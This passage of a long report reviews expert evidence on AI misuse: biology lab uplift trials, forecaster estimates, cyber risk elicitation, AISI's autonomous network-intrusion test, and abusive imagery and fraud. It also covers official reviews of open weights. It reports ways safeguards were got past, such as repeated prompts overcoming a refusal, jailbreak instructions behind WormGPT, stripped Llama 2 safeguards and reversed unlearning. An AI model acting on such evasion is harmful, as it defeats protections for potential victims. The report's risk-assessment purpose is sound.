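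Results on the separate tasks were a little more favourable to the models. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without. That difference was significant, but one significant result among several comparisons could be due to chance.

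Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a single statistical model, an analysis they decided on after seeing the results. It suggested that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also broke the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the group with language models completed each step except the final step of the DNA task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes signs of a modest benefit and "some confidence" that the effect was not large.

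Partial progress matters for risk because a real attacker isn't limited to eight weeks, and someone who gets further in that time may finish within six months. But the trial gave participants a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The success rates therefore don't measure the chance that an attack would succeed.

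Other results suggest that participants struggled to use the models effectively. Forty per cent of those with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could interpret images. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the participants who used models most did no better on the cell task than the others, so more use alone would probably not have changed the results much.

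### How well forecasters predicted it

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would complete all three core tasks.

| | Without models | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

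The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists were the least accurate, even though they knew the most about the work. The groups were small and their differences were not statistically significant, but the order stayed the same in more than 75% of the re-runs that Parry and colleagues simulated from the same answers.

The virologists' largest error was overestimating beginners' ability rather than the effect of AI. They predicted that nearly a third of beginners would succeed with the internet alone, but only one in fifteen did. Their two medians differ by 10 percentage points, not much more than the superforecasters' 8. Perhaps people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. This could affect their views on misuse, because someone who thinks beginners are already quite capable will also think that many people could attempt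 an attack.

Most forecasters had expected models to help, and the trial's results gave them a reason to lower their estimates of the danger. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, this time knowing those results and one another's forecasts. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. Parry and colleagues give the first median for the full panel as 0.3% in the text but imply in a footnote that it was 0.2%.

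The 15 people who had predicted the trial best (ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists) started lower, at 0.18%, and went down to 0.10%. Their accuracy on the trial is some reason to trust these estimates, but predicting how students will do in a laboratory is different from predicting a rare disaster, which also depends on how many people want to cause one.

The forecasters' estimates moved much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that more information builds consensus. But the forecasters saw one another's estimates as well as the trial's results, so some may simply have moved their own towards their peers'.

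### What they would make of a stronger result

Parry and colleagues also asked how the forecasters would react to a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If half of those with models succeeded, the median would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% the first panel gave for a world where half of non-experts could make influenza.

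The forecasters estimated that a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double the risk. That is reasonable, because an attacker has other obstacles to overcome and better laboratory skills don't make more people want to start an epidemic. Some of the original risk also comes from accidents in professional laboratories, which have little to do with whether beginners can use a chatbot.

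The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. After they learned how the 2025 trial had gone, their median forecast for the success rate with models was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one success in a group of 77 people, so half the panel gave practically the same answer. They agreed closely that there would be very little progress, less than a year after most experts in the first study had been wrong by at least five years about how quickly models would improve. The 2026 median looks like the 2025 result with a small amount added.

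### Bad advice from the models

Some people concluded from the trial that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that no text can teach, so better models wouldn't help much. Others concluded that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for an answer in the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Their analysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, was a joint project of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, published in November 2026.

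They concentrated on the DNA task. Its first step, which people can do entirely on a computer, is to choose which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so fewer failed in the lab than the original count had suggested.

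The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 41% (12 out of 29), rather than the 21% (12 out of 56) implied by the original count. If all 60 people had made the right choice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed at the hands-on stage anyway.

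The models often gave wrong advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. That removes one obstacle that held participants back in 2025. Hands-on skill was still an obstacle, since most of the people with a workable plan failed to carry it out, and they had yet to produce a virus.

Models helped more in a separate trial in which the whole task was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with ordinary internet access got about 5% of the questions right, and those who also had language models got more than 17%. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. The exception was a test of long written answers about virology, on which the people with models scored slightly lower, though not significantly. The trial included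 the Virology Capabilities Test, so a beginner with a model can score much higher on that test and still be unable to do the work in a laboratory.

The only other hands-on evidence comes from much smaller studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a study in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory were asked to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Those with a reasoning model tended to do better than those with only the internet, but ten people are far too few for a firm conclusion.

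### Trials take longer than releases

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. One of its co-authors, writing for METR, notes that four new frontier models appeared during the trial. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting also complained that research lags behind the models. One said that the research guiding policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022.

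METR proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. Skilled staff to run such trials are harder to find than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known set of written biology questions. Under this plan, a company might release a model, learn months later that it helps beginners more than expected, and could then tighten the safeguards.

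METR says this works only if the company can reverse the release, which rules out open weights. A developer that plans to publish weights would have to wait for the trial or rely on written tests, which the 2025 results showed to be poor predictors of laboratory success.

### Trained scientists and newer models

The trial tested beginners, but a trained biologist may get more out of a model. An expert can spot a wrong answer and knows what to ask next. METR calls for trials of how much AI helps teams of experts, and expects these trials to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. No one appears to have published a large laboratory trial of trained scientists.

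In 2024 OpenAI ran a written trial of GPT-4 with 50 doctoral-level biologists and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' plans by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a clearer effect for Claude Mythos Preview. Doctoral-level biologists who used its models scored 0.64 out of 1 on written protocols, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully workable. The biologists' gains may carry over to the laboratory better than a beginner's would, because they already have the manual skills. But there are far fewer biologists like these than beginners, and they needed less help to begin with.

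Newer models still have trouble with some research decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which came from the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to choose well. A trained scientist could supply such a hint, but a beginner usually couldn't. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

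Developers are nevertheless more worried than they were in 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the second judgement and pointed out that the judgement depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The most recent automated test for that level of danger that the reviewers knew of was from May.

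Anthropic's first judgement concerns people similar to the participants in the Active Site trial, half of whom were studying biology. The judgement is hard to reconcile with a forecast that only 7% of them would succeed with 2026 models, unless "meaningfully help" can mean helping someone make more progress without succeeding. A repeat of the trial would test both the judgement and the forecast, but none seems to have appeared so far.

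## Expert judgement on cyberattacks and abusive imagery

Experts on hacking, fraud and sexual abuse imagery study crimes that happen every day. They can test current models against realistic targets, and those who study imagery can count the illegal files. Biosecurity experts, by contrast, have to forecast a kind of disaster that nobody is known to have caused with a language model.

### Turning hacking puzzles into probabilities

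Security experts have made few numerical estimates of how much language models help attackers. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) collected some for *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, at a two-hour online workshop for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk. They invited 20 people who knew both cybersecurity and AI, and nine attended. The organisers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question, and two others left halfway, so the first two questions have estimates from seven people and the later ones from five.

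In the scenario, a criminal group sends targeted emails to staff at one of America's 500 largest listed companies. The group gets into the company's systems, installs malware, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts estimated the chance that the group succeeds at one step, making and deploying the malware. They started from professional forecasters' estimate that a group without a language model has a 25% chance of succeeding at that step.

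The experts then made conditional forecasts for models of increasing skill, using five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles with a record of how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They estimated the group's chance of success if each puzzle in turn was the hardest that its model could reliably solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. Their revised answers for the first four puzzles were:

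| Fastest human time on the puzzle | Experts | Lowest estimate | Median | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 7 | 25.5% | 28% | 30% |
| 42 minutes | 7 | 27% | 35% | 45% |
| About 2 hours | 5 | 30% | 32% | 45% |
| About 4 hours | 5 | 33% | 55% | 60% |

The median fell slightly at the two-hour puzzle. One expert thought this puzzle was more tedious than creative and relied on a well-documented trick, so solving it was weak evidence of how useful a model would be in a real attack.

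Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2025 raised the chance of completing this step from 25% to between 30% and 35%, a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%, a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. If nothing else changes, the chance of completing the whole attack rises by the same factors.

The experts had to assume that the criminals could already use the model's full abilities, either because they had got past its safeguards or because they had the weights. They therefore estimated how much a raw model helps a criminal who has one. The benefit of restricting access depends on how often safeguards fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that a group has a 50% chance of getting past a commercial service's safeguards, and that the model raises its chance of making working malware from 25% to 55%. The group's overall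 chance is then 40% with the guarded service and 55% with a raw model. If the safeguards nearly always failed, the raw model would give the group almost no advantage over the guarded service.

### Why the experts disagreed

The experts had worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. For the four-hour puzzle, the three remaining members of one group answered 55%, 60% and 60%, while both remaining members of the other answered 33%.

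The more worried group argued that many criminal gangs have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them greatly. The other group argued that making real malware means handling many connected problems at once, while each puzzle is isolated. They also thought few criminals would know how to build the software that lets a language model work efficiently. One of them admitted being unable to solve the puzzle in four hours, but still gave it only 33% because building such tools was hard.

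Discussion may have made each group look more united than it was. On the first question, one member of the sceptical group began at 75% and the others at about 25%. After five minutes of discussion, that member had moved to 30%. Participants also said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty nudged them to raise their estimate each time. Several asked how good the company's defences were and how long the criminals had, neither of which the scenario specified.

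Murray and colleagues think more puzzles wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the experts disputed what the puzzles showed about real attacks. They recommend measuring uplift directly, by testing how much better people do with a model than without one.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a larger study by SaferAI and its partners later in 2025, covered nine attack scenarios. Nine security experts estimated the figures for one of these scenarios in two rounds. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more when the imagined model was more capable.

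In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time increased the expected yearly damage. But most of the estimates came from language models simulating experts, with one human expert checking for implausible values. Neither amateurs nor professionals consistently benefited more from AI. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

Such estimates also go out of date quickly. AISI measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks, in human working time, that the best models can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, then revised the doubling time to 4.7 months three months later. At the faster rate, the length would have grown about 22-fold between March 2025, when Murray and colleagues published their results,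 and December 2026.

### AISI's hardest network

AISI has since run a much more realistic test than the puzzles. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. The work took five months. AISI had left its earlier networks with a weak route for models to find, but it did not leave one in Zero Energy.

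| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The much-quoted time of five hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, was GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are also consistent with a true success rate somewhat below 100%, though probably not below about 78%. That is still a large change since April, when AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish a smaller, weakly defended network, could do so in three of ten attempts.

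Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders and responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no passwords, they effectively started with a foothold in the network. In its next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold.

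The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to search but fewer ways to break in. The models had no internet access, which a criminal would have. AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

### What a raw model of that strength would add

The test shows fairly directly how a raw version of GPT-6.2 Astra could help a criminal. The public version has safeguards, and OpenAI gives approved security specialists a more permissive version and monitors their use of it. If anyone could download a model this capable and remove its safeguards, a criminal would need only a foothold in a poorly monitored network and a few hundred dollars.

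In 2025, some experts doubted that a model good at isolated puzzles could manage a whole attack. There is now much less reason for that doubt, because the two Astra models planned one, recovered from failures, tested hypotheses and built their own tools. But people monitor real networks, and AISI did not test whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage before someone stopped them.

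Good monitoring may not be enough when attempts are cheap. If security teams stopped 95% of these attacks, an attacker could still succeed at five out of 100 companies for a total of about $17,000, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. Open-weight models can be even cheaper. A long run on AISI's earlier network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of these open models. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusal.

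The strongest models still fail on many real systems. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% in the first three categories. The categories may not reflect what is difficult for a model, since GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

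A model qualifies for OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating if it can either develop working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from only a broad goal. AISI considers its test result to be evidence for the rating, particularly on the second criterion. Irregular's results suggest that the first criterion is harder to meet.

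No open-weight model is known to match GPT-6.2 Astra. If the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured earlier in 2026 still holds, a match would appear between about March and June 2027. But AISI measured that lag before any open model had matched the large jumps of April 2026, and it warns that the figure may not predict when one will.

### Attacks in 2026

Evidence from real attacks is more recent and less dramatic. In September 2026, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. But experts still hadn't seen exploitation increase to match the large number of newly found flaws, Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented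 rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the tools as "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a language model carry out an attack step by step. Security professionals use such frameworks to test their own defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

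The NCSC attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to these frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This is probably the most direct official statement that downloadable models are already helping attackers. Criminals can now download the tools too, which undermines the sceptical experts' argument from 2025 that few criminals could build good tools around a language model. Still, illegal resellers sell access to hosted models, so some attackers would have had help even if nobody had published any weights.

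The agency also gave reasons for calm. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. More AI-assisted attacks don't necessarily mean more attacks overall, since some criminals may have switched to AI from other tools. The annual assessment in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is consistent with this. The agency expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale, but not to change their goals.

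The criminals observed in the autumn used cheap models to find neglected weaknesses, while AISI tested OpenAI's best models, without safeguards, on a network built to resist attack. The NCSC responded to AISI's test with a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

### Do defenders need the same models?

Models that help attackers find flaws can also help defenders find and fix them. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to search a test version of their own research platform for configuration errors. They found and fixed several, including a previously unknown one that let an intruder impersonate other users. Software makers have benefited too. Horne said that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project (which maintains the core of a widely used operating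 system) had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

Even so, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. An attacker can let a model act freely on someone else's network and accept that it will sometimes break things. Chismon argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely, and that ideas for autonomous defence are too immature to rely on. A fix also protects only those who install it, so many new fixes can leave organisations that are slow to install them exposed to flaws that are now public.

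Even if defenders need the strongest models, that doesn't mean everyone needs unrestricted access to them. AISI sees the delay before open models catch up as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Vetted access gives approved specialists a head start, but it may miss a small company or a volunteer who maintains important free software. Open weights would reach both and let a company search its own code without sending it to anyone else, but criminals would get the model on the same day. The case for open release in cybersecurity is strongest for models that can find common flaws but can't carry out a whole attack alone. It weakens if attackers can exploit the flaws a model finds before defenders can fix them.

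### Sexual abuse imagery

People already use downloadable models to make abusive sexual imagery, so experts don't need to forecast this kind of misuse. Most of the evidence concerns image generators, which are a different technology from language models, but people download, alter and privately run both in much the same way.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove sexual images of children from the internet, found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a single month (*How AI is being used to create child sexual abuse imagery*, 2023). Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. The IWF pointed out that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make images offline, where nobody could detect it. It has since reported an increase in AI-generated abuse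 videos, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025.

Those figures depend partly on where the IWF looks, and they don't show how many of the files came from open models. *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), the one study that covered all six of Kapoor and colleagues' steps, looked more closely at the tools. It found that offenders mainly used versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights. At the time, realistic AI-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse files in the communities it studied, but the share was growing.

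In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to produce thousands of sexual images of children. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation against a group that distributed AI-generated abuse material.

These images harm real children. Offenders have adapted models to produce new images of known victims, and realistic fakes can make investigators spend time searching for a child who doesn't exist. Adults are targets too. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants for making images of identifiable people, most of them women. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times. Making one could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a home computer.

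A commercial service can cause the same harm if its safeguards are weak. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Because xAI hosted the model, it could restrict the feature after the outcry, which the developer of a downloaded model could not have done.

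### Fraud

Language models contribute more directly to fraud, but the contribution of raw models is harder to isolate. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent targeted test emails to 101 volunteers. Among those who received messages researched and written entirely by an AI system, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for messages by human experts. Only 12% clicked the link in ordinary bulk emails. The researchers used commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, not raw ones. A fraudulent email can look like a legitimate one, so a request to write one often contains nothing that a model would refuse.

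Criminals seem to use whichever models are convenient. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots that sellers advertised to criminals as WormGPT. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and the other on xAI's Grok, with instructions that got around its safeguards. Restricting raw models might therefore push some fraudsters towards commercial services without stopping them, but it could still help because those services can close suspicious accounts.

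### How the fields compare

| | Observed harm | Attacker's remaining obstacles | Benefit to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No known mass-casualty attack with a language model's help | Materials, laboratory skill, checks on DNA orders | Faster research, but vaccines and treatments take time |
| Cyberattacks | More AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, mostly through familiar weaknesses | Security teams, up-to-date software, the best-protected systems | Large, if organisations install the fixes |
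| Sexual imagery | Thousands of illegal images and videos | Very few after downloading a model | Small, since detecting images doesn't require public image generators |
| Fraud | Common, but the share due to raw models is unclear | Spam filters, bank checks, moving the money | Moderate, mainly in spotting scams |

The evidence that open access increases misuse is strongest for sexual imagery, where making the image is the crime and an offender who has a model faces few other obstacles. That evidence doesn't apply to pandemics, because an attacker would still have to do difficult laboratory work. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues nevertheless rated weapons and cyberattacks as more likely to cause a catastrophe, a measure that leaves out most everyday harm.

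Cybersecurity is changing fastest. In early 2025, experts thought the models of the time raised a criminal group's chance of making working malware by five to ten percentage points. By the end of 2026, a model without safeguards could take over a hardened network that nobody was monitoring. Defenders can use the same abilities, so the risk added by a raw model of that strength depends heavily on how quickly they find and fix their own weaknesses before such a model becomes public.

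## Official reports, consultations and open letters

Many experts who have never answered a survey about access to AI models have signed an open letter, commented on a government consultation or helped to write an official report. Newspapers often cite these texts as the view of "experts", but their value as evidence depends on how they were written. If people who disagree spend days negotiating a text, it will contain only what all of them can accept. Signatures collected for a finished letter come mainly from people who already agree with it, and nobody counts those who declined to sign.

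### The US government's review

President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 called for a review of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public for comments and published its report in July 2024. The report's *Public Safety* chapter covers two dangers of misuse: untrained people making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and attackers automating the search for software flaws.

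The agency accepted most of the usual arguments that open weights are riskier. It cited researchers who stripped the safeguards from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. People also get past the safeguards of closed models, but the developer of a closed model can respond in ways that don't work reliably on downloaded weights.

The agency was much less sure how much danger this added. It wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with such weapons than they could get from the internet. That strong claim fits awkwardly with another passage in the chapter, which calls the comparison with closed models and search engines "unclear". The agency expected open models to help cyberattackers most with phishing and similar deception in the near term. It thought hackers might not bother to replace tools that already worked.

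Some of its most concrete evidence was about Evo, a biology model trained on DNA. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reported that, less than a month after Evo's release, someone had trained it further on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Those viruses are not known to cause disease, but the example showed how quickly other people can add abilities that a developer left out.

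The agency thought that access to open weights could raise risk but didn't know by how much. It advised against restrictions for the time being because the evidence didn't justify them, but it didn't rule them out later. It recommended that the government collect evidence about open and closed models, check it against agreed warning signs, and act if a model showed them, possibly by limiting access. The recommendations weren't binding, and President Trump revoked the order that prompted the review in January 2025.

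### The 332 comments

The agency received 332 comments, totalling more than half a million words. Dean W. Ball, a policy writer, used language models to review them and reported the results in Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus both estimated that about 80% of the comments broadly favoured open models. Ball's own impression was nearer 70%, but he did not have time to check by hand.

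Almost all the commenters acknowledged that open models carried some risk, but only a minority wanted to ban or severely restrict them. Nearly all the organisations in that minority were non-profits focused on AI safety. The supporters of openness were a broader group that included the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the American Civil Liberties Union and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sold closed models, did not ask for restrictions.

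The 80% figure includes people who disagree on an important point. Many of the "supporters" thought the most advanced models should start out closed, and that they or similar models should become open after a delay. Somebody with that view would oppose unrestricted access to the best raw model of the day, but still count as a supporter of open models.

The commenters also chose themselves. A company that builds on open models probably has more reason to spend a week on a submission than a mildly worried virologist does. Ball acknowledges that technology companies were overrepresented and that the analysis covers only those who commented. He was not a neutral reader either. He had submitted a comment himself, had just criticised a Californian bill to regulate AI models, and concluded that openness should be the default unless its opponents could make their case. Support for restrictions was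 concentrated in safety groups, which is also hard to interpret. Those groups may have studied the risk most closely, or they may have attracted people who were already worried.

Two years later, Ball was OpenAI's head of strategic futures. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, he warned that the dominance of open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". By then, open models had improved greatly and Ball had joined a company that mostly sells closed ones. Either change could have influenced him, and "AI communism" suggests he was worried about economics at least as much as misuse.

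### The Carnegie meeting

In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, brought together experts from AI companies, universities and civil society organisations in Bellagio, Italy, for several days of structured discussion. It wanted to find out what people on different sides could agree on. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), signed by all 18 authors, lists seven points of "emerging consensus" and 17 open questions.

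This is better evidence of agreement than a letter, because the participants held a wide range of views and had to settle on common wording. Still, Carnegie chose whom to invite, and people with no interest in compromise may have been less likely to come. The authors speak only for themselves, and the seven points do not bind them or their employers.

The authors agreed that public access to the vast majority of models released by then had not caused known harms greater than the apparent benefits. They also had no "compelling evidence" that any major AI company had published an open model it clearly shouldn't have. They called this judgement tentative because nobody knew how to assess a model's overall effect on the world. They were more worried about small models, especially those designed to do harm, which they described as a known but neglected problem.

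They also agreed that some models could be too dangerous to release openly straight away. They mainly meant future models, but thought a few existing ones might be too dangerous as well. They recommended "precautionary friction" for such models, for example by giving a few people access first and gradually admitting more. They wanted developers to weigh the marginal risks and benefits of each release, but left open which baseline to use.

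Bateman and colleagues thought that publishing a model's weights tends to increase both the good and the harm it can do. But they did not assume that closed models were safe, because a closed model loses much of its safety advantage if its owner doesn't monitor users or enforce the rules. They listed as an open question how often closed models really have this advantage, because companies had published too little about their monitoring to tell.

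They also disagreed about whether better tests would settle release decisions. Some hoped that tests would show how close a model was to being dangerous, while others expected people to keep arguing about what counted as dangerous. The authors described the choice as partly a value judgement because it depends on how much risk and uncertainty the people deciding will accept. They agreed that some models should not be open, but not on which ones or who should decide.

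### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a much larger project, a regular assessment of the science. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. More than 30 people wrote the report, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The advisory panel then commented on a complete draft, as did a group of senior researchers and people from industry and civil society.

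The writers had full control of the content of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and accepted comments where they thought it appropriate. A government that disliked a sentence about open weights could object to it but couldn't veto it, so the governments did not endorse the text. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. According to its disclaimer, the AI safety report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government, so it is a mistake to cite a sentence from it as something that "100 experts" or "30 countries" agree on.

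Still, it is hard to dismiss as the work of one faction. The writing group included Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who led the 2024 paper that found little evidence for many claims about open models. It also included Stephen Casper, who led the 2026 paper on unsolved problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Arvind Narayanan, who had called panic about open release unwarranted, was a senior adviser. Industry reviewers came from Meta and Hugging Face as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

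The report describes scams, blackmail and fake intimate imagery made with AI as well documented, but notes that "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited". It also says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) had discussed open weights in more detail three months earlier, in the project's *Second Key Update*. They point out that people can run and alter downloaded models "without oversight and control by the initial developer", and they describe the techniques for reducing this risk as immature. For instance, researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before release, but other people can reverse this by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. Removing dangerous topics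 from the pretraining data seems to work better. Safeguards in general are also unreliable, according to the update, since skilled attackers who had ten attempts could still get past them about half the time.

Neither document recommends a policy. A minister who read the passage on immature techniques could decide to restrict open weights or to fund research into better techniques.

Singapore's government organised a related exercise that produced a research agenda in July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The agenda drew on a meeting in May and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call managing the misuse of open-weight models "a shared international interest", because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release. They also link powerful downloadable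 models to "many misuse incidents". They want developers to test what a model could do after someone deliberately retrained it for harm. They also want research into how society can withstand misuse, because they think prevention alone won't be enough once the weights are public.

The contributors included staff of Meta and Alibaba, which are known for publishing weights, so their agreement is stronger evidence than if everyone had come from companies that sell closed models. But the list of contributors doesn't show who accepted which sentence, and the agreement was about what to study rather than what to forbid.

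### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and said it would publish the weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, reports followed that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Four days later, on 24 July, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

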